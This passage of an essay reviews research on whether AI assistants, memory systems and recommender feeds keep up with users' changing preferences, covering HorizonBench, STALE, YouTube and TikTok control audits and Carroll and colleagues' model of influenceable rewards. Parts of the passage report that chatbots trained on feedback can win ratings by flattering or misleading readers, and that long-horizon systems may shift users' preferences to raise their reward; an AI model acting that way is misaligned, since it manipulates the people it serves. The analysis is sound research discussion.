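The participants took the same tests again two weeks later. On the survey, the agents matched 68.85 per cent of people's first answers, while the people themselves repeated 81.25 per cent of them. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / person's own consistency = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

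This is the source of the widely quoted claim that the agents were 85 per cent as accurate as people are about themselves. The reasoning behind it is limited but fair, since no model can perfectly predict someone who answers partly at random.

However, dividing by consistency treats every changed answer as noise, even when the person has changed their mind. Suppose an agent matches 69 of Ines's first 100 answers and she repeats 81 of them, so the agent scores 0.85. If she had also changed her mind about 12 more questions during the fortnight, she would repeat only 69, and the agent's score would rise to 1.0. It would look as accurate as Ines herself, although it had no new information about her and was now out of date on 12 more questions. According to *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI,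 participants took the tests twice "because people's preferences often change". If that was the reason, dividing by consistency is the wrong correction for a delegate, which ought to follow the change.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues argue that two weeks is too short for many attitudes to change. On most questions, their participants were more consistent than people in the survey's long-term panels, who were interviewed two years apart. That makes noise the more likely explanation for most of the changed answers. But this doesn't justify using the same correction for a delegate trained two years ago.

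The revision uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, drops some questions that were too close to those in the interview, and reports accuracy alongside people's consistency instead of leading with the ratio of the two. Agents that had both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions matched 72.8 per cent of her first answers, but only 70.7 per cent of the answers she gave two weeks later. For agents that knew only basic facts such as age, race and political ideology, the figure barely changed, from 60.4 to 60.3 per cent. A small part of what the better-informed agents had learned seems to have been true of the person only around the day she first answered.

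The agents were also more consistent than the people they simulated. They gave the same survey answer about 95 per cent of the time when the researchers ran them twice, compared with 80 per cent for the people when asked two weeks apart. This consistency may only mean that a delegate is repeating one reading of an old transcript, but a user could easily mistake it for a sign that the delegate knows her mind better than she does. Good survey scores also did not carry over to decisions about money. In the games, none of the agents predicted people's choices more closely than a guess of the average choice.

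A test of AI delegates could ask people about the answers they changed. If Ines changed 19 answers the second time, she might say that 12 were toss-ups and that she had changed her mind about the other 7. The researchers could then allow for the 12 toss-ups and score the agent on the other 7 against her current views.

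## HorizonBench: assistants that answer with outdated preferences

In the kidney study, nobody could say for certain which changed answers reflected a change of mind. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in HorizonBench (version of 19 November 2026) by simulating users whose preferences change at a known time and for a known reason. Researchers can then use its test questions to check whether an AI assistant has noticed the change.

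### One question from start to finish

A program lays out how a user's preferences develop over six months, and a language model then writes the conversations she might have had with an assistant. When a change is due, the language model invents a life event to explain it and gives new values to two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what she now prefers. Later conversations only sometimes reveal her new preferences.

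One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a traditional Asian restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September she has just been through a break-up. The assistant comforts her with an image of artisans restoring a temple mural, and she asks for more stories like that. Over the autumn there is a fire at her restaurant, the community helps to rebuild it, and she wins a national heritage award. By November, her recorded preference has changed from stories to step-by-step plans. On 4 December she is nervous about a radio debate the next day on the rezoning of her block, and after some preparation she asks for "a confidence jolt". The model under test reads the whole history and picks one of five replies:

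- a story about a lone advocate walking past shuttered shops at dawn, which fits her old preference
- a three-step plan for the debate, which fits her present one
- a series of questions for her to reflect on
- a burst of quick tips, such as keeping water nearby
- sympathy, and an invitation to breathe together for a moment

The plan is the correct answer. Any of the five would suit a nervous person on the night before a debate, so the model has to use information about Mei Ling to choose. The quick tips are also practical, so a model could account for her move away from stories and still choose the wrong answer. Li and colleagues therefore count separately how often a wrong answer reflects an outdated preference.

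The full set has 4,245 questions about 360 users, and 59 per cent of the questions concern a preference that has changed. The average history is about as long as a 400-page book.

The test is fair only if the new preference follows from the event. To check this, Li and colleagues showed three people the user's earlier preference and remarks about the event, and asked which of five values the user would hold afterwards. The majority picked the intended value on 86.7 per cent of the 60 questions. This is good evidence that the changes are not arbitrary, but it shows less about real people, who do not always react in the typical way. After a fire, one restaurant owner might want plans while another might want comforting stories more than ever, but the simulation always treats the reaction a language model predicts as the true one.

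### The human study behind the simulation

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to decide how often an event should change a simulated user's preferences. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, on matters such as food, daily routine and risk, using a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six again.

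Complete ratings were available for 470 events that had happened or were under way. In 17.5 per cent of them (confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9 per cent), between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The share depends heavily on this threshold, rising to 45.7 per cent at two points and falling to 6.6 per cent at four. Li and colleagues gave each simulated event a 15 per cent chance of changing the user's preferences.

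The study does not show that the events caused the changes. Ratings can also move without any life event, as answers did in the kidney study, and the 17.5 per cent figure is not adjusted for this. Participants whose plans fell through could have served as a comparison group, but the main estimate excludes their events. The sample was also unusual, since 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. And a planned outing is a poor guide to how a fire or a divorce affects someone. A rough figure is still enough for setting a parameter in a simulation.

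The participants also forecast their own ratings up to twelve weeks ahead. About a week after the last survey, they said how useful and acceptable they would find AI that takes account of their preferences. Li and colleagues have released the data but report no results on the forecasts or on these opinions of AI. Researchers could use the forecasts to test for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If people have this bias, it would weaken any instruction that depends on guessing what a later self will enjoy, whether a dementia directive or a rule for an assistant.

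### Results, and why some scores fall below guessing

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed (25.1 per cent on average) than on those that had not (27.9 per cent). When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated answer 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers.

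These effects are small. The models also did badly on preferences that had never changed, so most of their errors are unrelated to updating. The excess of outdated answers comes largely from questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of the three language models that wrote the conversations. Outdated answers made up 38.2 per cent of errors on o3's questions, but only 25.7 and 24.6 per cent on the other two models' questions. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences was more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points whichever model wrote the questions.

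Ten of the 25 models scored below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five language models without the full history, and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This filter removes questions that a model can answer from general good sense, so a model that relies on good sense does worse than guessing on the rest. Suppose most models would offer quick tips to a stranger who asked for a confidence jolt. Mei Ling's question would then pass the filter, and any model that ignored her history would tend to choose the tips too.

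Only 9.4 per cent of the 45,006 candidates passed. If the five models had guessed independently at random, about a third would have passed (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the models must often have found the right answer without the history. A score of 15 per cent therefore does not mean that an assistant would misjudge 85 per cent of a real user's requests. Comparing changed preferences with unchanged ones is safer, since both went through the same filter.

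Li and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which kept a question if at least three of the five models had missed it. Average accuracy rose from 27.0 to 38.9 per cent, and the outdated answer's share of errors rose from 38.2 to 54.3 per cent. Outdated preferences may therefore cause a larger share of errors on more ordinary questions than in the headline result.

### Failing to update and failing to remember

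A model might offer Mei Ling a story because it lost track of what happened in the autumn, or because it retained that information but did not work out what it implied. Shorter histories should help if forgetting is the whole problem. Li and colleagues generated some in which the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks. Scores on unchanged preferences rose from 28.9 to 31.4 per cent, but the gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened from 2.9 to 5.7 points.

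A separate 200-question test of two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gives clearer evidence. Li and colleagues cut each history down to the conversations in which the user expressed the old preference, discussed the life event, or later expressed the new preference. They added one sentence to each in which the user said outright what had changed.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
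|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, although it cut the typical history to less than a twentieth of its length. The added sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Both models could use a change that the user had stated, but they often failed to infer one that the user had not. On the 109 questions where the life event was the only sign of a change, Astra scored 20.2 per cent without the added sentence, no better than guessing.

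Argon's gain is less certain than Astra's. As a control, Li and colleagues added a sentence about the user clearing out her email inbox. This made no difference to Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points, so part of Argon's gain from the true sentence may have had little to do with its content. Even with the true sentence added, Astra still gave the outdated answer to about a quarter of the questions.

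Memory tools did not help, since most are designed to find what someone said. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten passages selected by keyword, similarity of meaning or date. Every model they tried did worse, and Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52 per cent to between 40 and 43. A request for encouragement shares few words with a report of a fire, so keyword search often missed the conversation about the life event. It found that conversation for 18.5 per cent of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1 per cent.

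Mem0, a program that writes memories as conversations arrive, left GPT-4.1's score almost unchanged (19.9 per cent against 19.3). Astra and Argon also took their own notes on the relevant conversations and then answered from the notes. They were told to record any preference that had changed, but they could record only the changes they had worked out. They scored 21.5 and 42.0 per cent respectively, lower than when they answered from the conversations themselves.

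### Memories that are no longer valid

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines a related failure, using 400 invented cases in which a later remark makes an earlier one invalid without contradicting it. In one, a user who has said he cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The researchers asked models three questions about each case, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 per cent overall.

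| Question | New remark concerns the same fact | New remark concerns a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does he still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Since he cycles every day, can you plan his bike maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

The cycling case belongs in the right-hand column, because the model has to infer a change in the user's commute from news about the user's leg. A case in the middle column might be someone who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In both columns, Gemini usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it directly, but it tended to go along with a request that assumed the old facts were still true. Users make such requests all the time, often because they have forgotten what they told the assistant.

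Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that reviews old entries whenever new information arrives and marks those that no longer hold. It raised the score of a weak model, GPT-4o mini, from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. But the same team designed both the prototype and the test, and the prototype scored only 32 and 43 per cent on the commuting type of question.

The broken leg also shows how an invalid memory differs from a superseded preference. The injury keeps the man off his bike for a few months, but it is no reason to think he has stopped enjoying cycling. His assistant should suggest the bus this week and keep the old entry for when he recovers. When judging answers, *PACMI* (2026), which presents a method for invalidating outdated memories, similarly penalises those that treat an old memory as current but not those that use it as evidence about the past. Ines's assistant would need to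 make the same distinction if she asked why she had turned down so many dinners last year.

Plain facts are easier to update than preferences. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of facts, such as which team an athlete plays for, and searched for the current one. Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53 per cent of the questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 92.5 per cent. Sorting by date doesn't help when the user's latest explicit statement is itself outdated, as in HorizonBench.

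These failures also occur outside simulations. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a Google feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's emails and photos. One known fault it lists is that Gemini may miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner.

### Whether the current preference is always the right answer

HorizonBench counts a reply as correct if it fits the user's current preference, regardless of how that preference arose or what it concerns. This is reasonable for most of the questions. About three-quarters of the simulated conversations are meant to be emotional support, storytelling or romance, where preferences often concern tone and format. Mei Ling liked stories because they comforted her. Her wish for them was conditional on its own persistence, in Parfit's sense, so she loses nothing when the assistant stops telling them. No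 one else is relying on her to like stories, and if the assistant guesses wrongly, she can ask for something else.

Preferences about style can affect more than style, though. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models everyday questions about health, money and safety, and added to their memory that the user "prefers short, simple answers". This raised the share of answers that left out something critical from 4–16 per cent to 12–64 per cent, depending on the model. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Even if the preference is current, a user who asked for brevity while planning a dinner menu has not agreed to go without safety warnings.

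The assumption is harder to defend when the older preference was the considered one. Suppose Mei Ling loses a public hearing in October because everyone she practised with had told her how good she was. She thinks about this for a week, then tells the assistant to start with the hardest questions before any debate about her block, even if she only wants cheering up. In November she wins her award and enjoys the praise, and the program changes her preferred form of encouragement to affirmations. The night before the radio debate, she asks for a confidence jolt. Under HorizonBench's scoring, praise would be correct and the hard questions outdated.

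Yet an assistant that offered the hard questions might have understood her better. She made the rule for this kind of evening and has never withdrawn it. The award suggests she enjoys praise, but she may well have enjoyed it in October too, and the award has no bearing on how she should prepare. The debate is also only a day away, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a decision can feel different just because it is near, even when the outcomes and information stay the same.

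In this example, the assistant has also inferred that she wants praise, whereas she stated the rule herself. Many HorizonBench questions are similar, in that the user never states the new preference and the model has to infer it from an event. A model therefore scores points by replacing the user's own statement with its estimate of what she would say now. A good assistant should do this for a taste in stories, but doing it for a rule she has thought about lets a forecast override her decision. Even Dworkin, who allows a competent person to cancel any earlier decision, requires that she actually change her mind.

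If Mei Ling said plainly that she wanted only praise tonight, the assistant should give it to her, perhaps after mentioning the rule. "A confidence jolt" is vaguer. The best reply may be to remind her what she asked for in October and ask whether she still wants it, but none of the five options does this. The scoring also can't distinguish a model that overlooked the award from one that noticed it but gave more weight to the rule. To test this, researchers would have to record whether each old preference was a habit or a decision, and include a question to the user as an answer option.

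Detecting the change would still matter in such a test, because an assistant that has not noticed Mei Ling's new taste for praise cannot warn her that it conflicts with her rule.

### Asking the user, and what it costs

An assistant that asks can rely on the user's own statement instead of an inference. The gains of 22 and 11 points give a rough idea of how much a one-sentence answer might help a model. But the assistant first has to detect that there is something to ask about, and the models that miss a change are the least likely to do so.

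Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, tested whether models ask the user when they should. They gave each model a piece of information about a user and a later situation, and had it choose between storing the information, using it once, checking it against an outside source, or asking the user. Asking was the right choice in only 12 of the 70 test cases, so the results are only suggestive. Given just the definitions of the four options, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each asked in 6 of the 12, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, asked in none. With a short set of rules, Haiku asked in 9 and Sonnet in 8. The scoring treats a needless question as less harmful than a wrong entry in the user's permanent record, but the study did not measure either harm.

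A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the probability that a stored preference is outdated, L the harm of acting on it if it is, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If her answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when

p · L > c

The HorizonBench surveys suggest a rough value for p after a planned event. Large changes followed 17.5 per cent of events, and in those cases an average of 2.61 of the six related ratings moved. The chance that a given rating moved is therefore about 0.175 × 2.61 / 6, or 7.6 per cent. The true figure is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out events after which only one rating moved, or all six. At 7.6 per cent, a question is worth asking only if acting on an outdated preference would be at least about 13 times as bad as an interruption.

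By this standard, the assistant should try a plan and see how Mei Ling responds rather than ask whether she still likes stories. But it should ask her before relying on something she said in the spring to give up the lease on her restaurant. If Ines has accepted eight invitations in a row, p is much higher than 7.6 per cent in her case. Asking her whether to stop declining dinners would take a few seconds and could spare her months of missed evenings.

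It is less clear what users want. Nobody interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, objected to being asked before the companion used a memory, but the study cautions that this does not mean they all want to confirm every time. Some information could expire. One participant suggested of a passing mood, "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

A question can also do harm. Asking a newly divorced man "Shall I book a table for your anniversary?" is hardly kinder than suggesting it. The study proposes, but did not test, that such questions should not reveal the information behind them. For example, the assistant could ask whether he would like anything planned for that week. Timing also matters, because Mei Ling will probably answer a question about her October rule differently on a quiet Sunday than on the night before a debate.

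Finally, the assistant has to keep applying the user's answer. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a father who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course because his son plays, and whom Gemini takes for a golf lover. The suggested remedy is to tell Gemini "I don't like golf". But Venkatachary concedes that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections, and may recommend a steakhouse a week after the user has said that he doesn't usually eat steak. That user has been interrupted and still gets a recommendation based on the outdated preference.

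## Recommender feeds: past clicks, present requests and preferences the system has changed

People have corrected feeds in this way for years, with mixed success. A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform's software picks for each user, mainly by predicting what she will watch, like or linger over. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, put views on YouTube Shorts alone at 200 billion a day, so feeds are among the most widely used systems that choose for people based on their past behaviour.

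Suppose Ines comes home from night shifts too tired to sleep and watches clips of strangers arguing. After two weeks her feed shows little else. She decides she has had enough and presses "Not interested". This reverses Margo's case, because Ines's viewing record consists of impulses and her present request is her considered wish.

Within days, her request may in turn become the older wish. At four on Thursday morning she watches three more of the clips, and a feed that learns from every view will count them against the request. But watching them need not mean that she has revoked it, just as her tap on "accept" for the night before an early shift need not have revoked her earlier wish.

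### Clicks and stated wishes

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which people show by their choices, and stated preferences, which they report when asked. Feeds rely mostly on revealed preferences. Franklin and colleagues report that commercial systems have widely abandoned users' ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the better guide to what users want.

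Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

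Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the tweets it chose expressed much more anger, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses their tweets. Time spent was therefore a misleading measure of what people wanted from political tweets, though the overall result gives little support to the idea that feeds ignore users' wishes altogether.

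Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about the same. Perhaps people want, even on reflection, to see their opponents insulted. Or perhaps answering the same question about twenty tweets in a row involves little reflection. The choice was also narrow, since the engagement algorithm had supplied about half the tweets.

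### Whether the buttons work

A stated wish makes a difference only if the feed responds to it. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested this on YouTube in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation. Volunteers installed a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button, and Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains that the extension randomly assigned them to groups. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested" or a "Don't recommend channel", removed the video from the watch history, or, in a control group, did nothing.

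The analysis covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Research assistants judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. Mozilla found that, compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the history prevented 29 per cent, a dislike prevented 12 per cent and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent.

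It is unclear how high these figures should be. Someone who rejects a video about dieting may only dislike the presenter, and Mozilla concedes that one press of a button need not remove a topic. YouTube told Gizmodo that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Concern about echo chambers is reasonable for political news, but it is a weak reason to keep showing Ines videos of arguments in car parks.

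A later test produced a very different figure for "Not interested". In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations, each by repeating a single method. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations on average. Mozilla's volunteers had rejected about five videos each and otherwise used YouTube as usual. The studies also measured different things, and YouTube may have changed its software in between, but the results suggest that the button works for someone who keeps pressing it, which few tired people will do. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44 per cent of participants did not know the button existed.

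Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, audited TikTok's mobile app with accounts they controlled. Over 200 videos, an account watched everything about one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped the rest. The researchers then copied its history into several new accounts to compare different behaviour after an identical past. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped the topic and others marked it "Not Interested". Both methods made the topic appear less often. The button usually worked better, but users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it. In a third phase, some copies went back to watching the topic, and many of their feeds filled up with it again, though this was less common for sports betting.

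Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, a term that suits gambling better than cooking. Someone who rejects cooking videos in January and watches them to the end in March may simply have regained her interest, in which case the feed is right to recommend them again. A man who does the same with betting videos may be giving in to an urge he still wants to resist, even though his viewing record could show the same pattern as hers.

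TikTok also has a keyword filter and a control that refreshes the whole feed, neither of which Kaplan and colleagues tested. The filter is the closest of these controls to a directive, because it is a standing instruction about a subject the user has named. A refresh restarts personalisation, discarding accurate predictions along with inaccurate ones. If Ines still watches the clips after night shifts, the system will start recommending them again.

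Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, so that users would not have to keep correcting the feed themselves. Ines could write "avoid arguments in public", and Compass would remove some videos, add others and occasionally ask her whether a particular video fell under the rule. Because YouTube's algorithm responds to behaviour, Compass would also simulate viewing that matched her stated wishes, in effect correcting the record of her behaviour by adding invented behaviour to it.

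In a ten-day trial with 15 people, videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of the feeds with Compass, compared with 20.3 per cent in a group whose members had to write their preferences and start each adjustment themselves. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the comparison group hardly ever did. The trial was very small, and Barua and colleagues attribute most of the better match to the automatic simulation, so it provides little evidence about the value of reflection itself. Compass also suggests preferences. If it proposes a rule just after Ines has disliked a video, her considered wish may partly result from the timing and wording of that suggestion.

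### When the feed has changed what the user wants

So far, Ines has wanted something different from what her feed showed her. Suppose instead that after several months she has come to like the clips and would say so if asked. Her clicks and stated wishes now match, and her feed would count as a success in a survey like the one on Twitter. But she might never have come to like the clips if the feed had not kept showing them to her.

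How often this happens is uncertain. *Constructive Alignment* cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing what they saw shifted the emotions they expressed. But Milli and colleagues cite a study that found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over up to three months. Neither result concerns tastes like Ines's, which may be easier to change than political loyalties.

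Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a model of the problem. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step. In the usual version, the system's action affects the next state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function R_θ depend on θ, the person's condition at the time, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probability of what comes next is

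T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

where s_t is the state of the world and a_t the system's action at time t. Since θ appears on both sides, an action can change the standard by which the person judges later actions.

Suppose a feed has two periods to fill, and Ines at first rates news at 5 and clickbait at 1. After a period of clickbait, she rates news at 2 and clickbait at 6. A period of news leaves her ratings unchanged.

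| Whose ratings count | News throughout | Clickbait throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| The self of each moment | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| The final self | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Only the final self prefers clickbait, and only because the feed showed it to her. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by every set of ratings the person could come to have. They compare eight objectives a developer might choose.

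### Eight objectives and where they fail

People often understand a choice better afterwards, which is a reason to judge the feed by Ines's final self. But this lets the feed change her into someone easier to please. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a good rating by flattering or misleading the reader.

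Feeds trained by reinforcement learning are closer to the objective that scores each moment by the user's preferences at that moment, because each click reflects what she prefers when she clicks. In the example, this objective favours news only because the feed plans for just two periods. Over n periods, news scores 5n and clickbait scores 1 + 6(n − 1), or 6n − 5. The two tie at five periods, and clickbait scores higher over six or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases. If changing the person leads to a higher average reward than she could ever have had unchanged, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

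A myopic feed, which plans for only one period, would show Ines news because 5 is more than 1. But it would also show her clickbait that was slightly more tempting than news at first and left her disappointed later. A system with a longer horizon could account for the disappointment, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Neither a short nor a long horizon is safe in general.

The initial self's ratings clearly favour news, but the developer has to decide when to measure them. If the developer first measures Ines's preferences after a month of clickbait, her "initial" ratings are 2 and 6, and the feed will keep following them even if she later tires of clickbait. Serving the initial self can also make the later one miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a man who longs to be a poet. An assistant that served that ambition would push him into a poet's life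 and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

The feed could instead serve the preferences that Ines would have developed without it. This "natural shifts" objective allows her preferences to change, but assumes that they would have changed for the better, or at least not for the worse. Under it, the feed also gets no credit for helping her develop preferences that she would not have reached alone. Under a stricter version, the feed may not alter the natural course of her preferences at all, and within that limit it serves the preferences she has at each moment. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that meets this constraint is to do nothing.

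A developer could also treat one set of ratings as correct and use it throughout. That works if the choice is right, but somebody has to make it, just as somebody has to choose the weights when averaging the selves in Pettigrew's way. Even with the right choice, pursuing those ratings may change the person who holds them, as it does with the poet.

### A condition that every self can accept

The eighth objective starts from what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every set of preferences the person could come to have, it scores at least as well as doing nothing:

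EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from policy π, as judged by the person in condition θ. From the policies that pass, the developer picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. This permits influence, as long as no self would rather the system had done nothing. For example, a language tutor could pass if it gave someone a love of Italian poetry that both her earlier and later selves would want her to have.

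Ines's case has only two possible sets of ratings. Her initial self rates seeing news throughout at 10 and clickbait throughout at 2, while her changed self rates them at 4 and 12. The result depends on what would happen if the feed did nothing.

| What doing nothing means | Initial self's score | Changed self's score | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines reads the news anyway | 10 | 4 | News |
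| She looks at an empty screen, worth 0 to both selves | 0 | 0 | News and clickbait |
| She goes for walks, worth 3 a period to both selves | 6 | 6 | Neither, though one period of each would pass |

The first row shows the limitation that Carroll and colleagues emphasise. The condition can be so cautious that it allows only what would have happened without the feed. *Constructive Alignment* predicts that it will often recommend inaction in practice. The second row shows that the condition can also be too permissive. If the alternative is bad enough, even clickbait meets the condition, and the final choice between policies doesn't exclude it because the changed self likes it best. A platform could therefore make its feed look better by comparing it with a blank page.

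The last row is the strangest, because news fails there on the grounds that the changed self would prefer a walk, although a feed that showed only news would never create her. Bykvist argues that we should ignore how a person would have felt about her life if she had never led it, and that seems right here. The changed self has not lived through two periods of news, and it is hard to see why she should have a veto over them. But if we remove her veto because she will never exist, we also have to ask whether her preferences count against the clickbait feed, which does create her, and the condition was meant to let us avoid deciding which selves count.

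### Whether she endorses it afterwards

*Constructive Alignment* proposes to accept that a system influences a person's preferences, but to limit that influence. One of its five constraints, reflective endorsement, judges a whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end. A course fails if, looking back, she would have much preferred some readily available alternative. The developer sets how strong that preference can be before the course fails.

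The proposal doesn't specify how to measure dissatisfaction. One simple way is to score each available course by Ines's final ratings, then subtract the score of the course she had from the highest score. If she saw news throughout, her final ratings are still 5 and 1, her course scores 10, and no available course scores more, so her dissatisfaction is zero. If she saw clickbait throughout, her final ratings are 2 and 6, her course scores 12, and her dissatisfaction is again zero because no available course scores more. Both courses pass, so the test doesn't distinguish the feed that left her preferences unchanged from the one that changed them.

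The test can even count against correcting a mistake. Suppose the feed shows clickbait for one period, then detects the effect and switches to news, but her ratings have not recovered by the end. She rates this course 6 + 2 = 8, while more clickbait would have scored 12. Her dissatisfaction is the difference, 4, so if the developer's limit is lower than that, the correction fails and continuing with clickbait passes. Waiting longer might help if her old ratings return, but someone has to decide how long to wait.

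The proposal does distinguish passing wants from goals, commitments and values. If Ines rates clickbait 6 but still wants to be someone who follows the news, she might look back on two periods of clickbait with regret, and the test would work as intended. The test fails when the feed has changed her values along with her tastes, which is the case that most needs a safeguard.

Its other constraints can rule out some changes that later endorsement cannot. One limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences compared with a chosen baseline. A strict enough limit would rule out the change in Ines's ratings, which moved by 3 points for news and 5 for clickbait. But suppose the feed had offered pop music and jazz, and a period of jazz had changed her ratings by exactly the same amounts. The limit would rule that out too, though few people would object to a feed teaching her to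 love jazz. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story can make the influence seem welcome without altering the mathematics.

A further constraint forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This could separate the clickbait case from the jazz case. If Ines came to prefer clickbait because misleading headlines convinced her that ordinary newspapers were hiding things, the feed would break the rule. Recommending jazz would not break it, because jazz would not mislead her about anything. The constraint would not rule out clickbait that is merely trivial.

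It may be more useful to look at how the change happened than at how much she likes the result. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden ways of changing preferences because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want. Learning and deliberately cultivating a taste don't have this problem, because the person knows what she is doing. On this view, Ines's approval counts for more if she knows how the feed influenced her.

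A feed could give her some of that knowledge. It could show her how much clickbait it had recommended each month and how her viewing changed afterwards, then offer her a few weeks without clickbait. This test is imperfect because she would consider the offer with her current preferences, and a few weeks may be too short to undo the change. But she might find that she did not miss the clips, or remember why she used to read the news. If she knows how she came to like the clips and still wants them back, the feed should show them.
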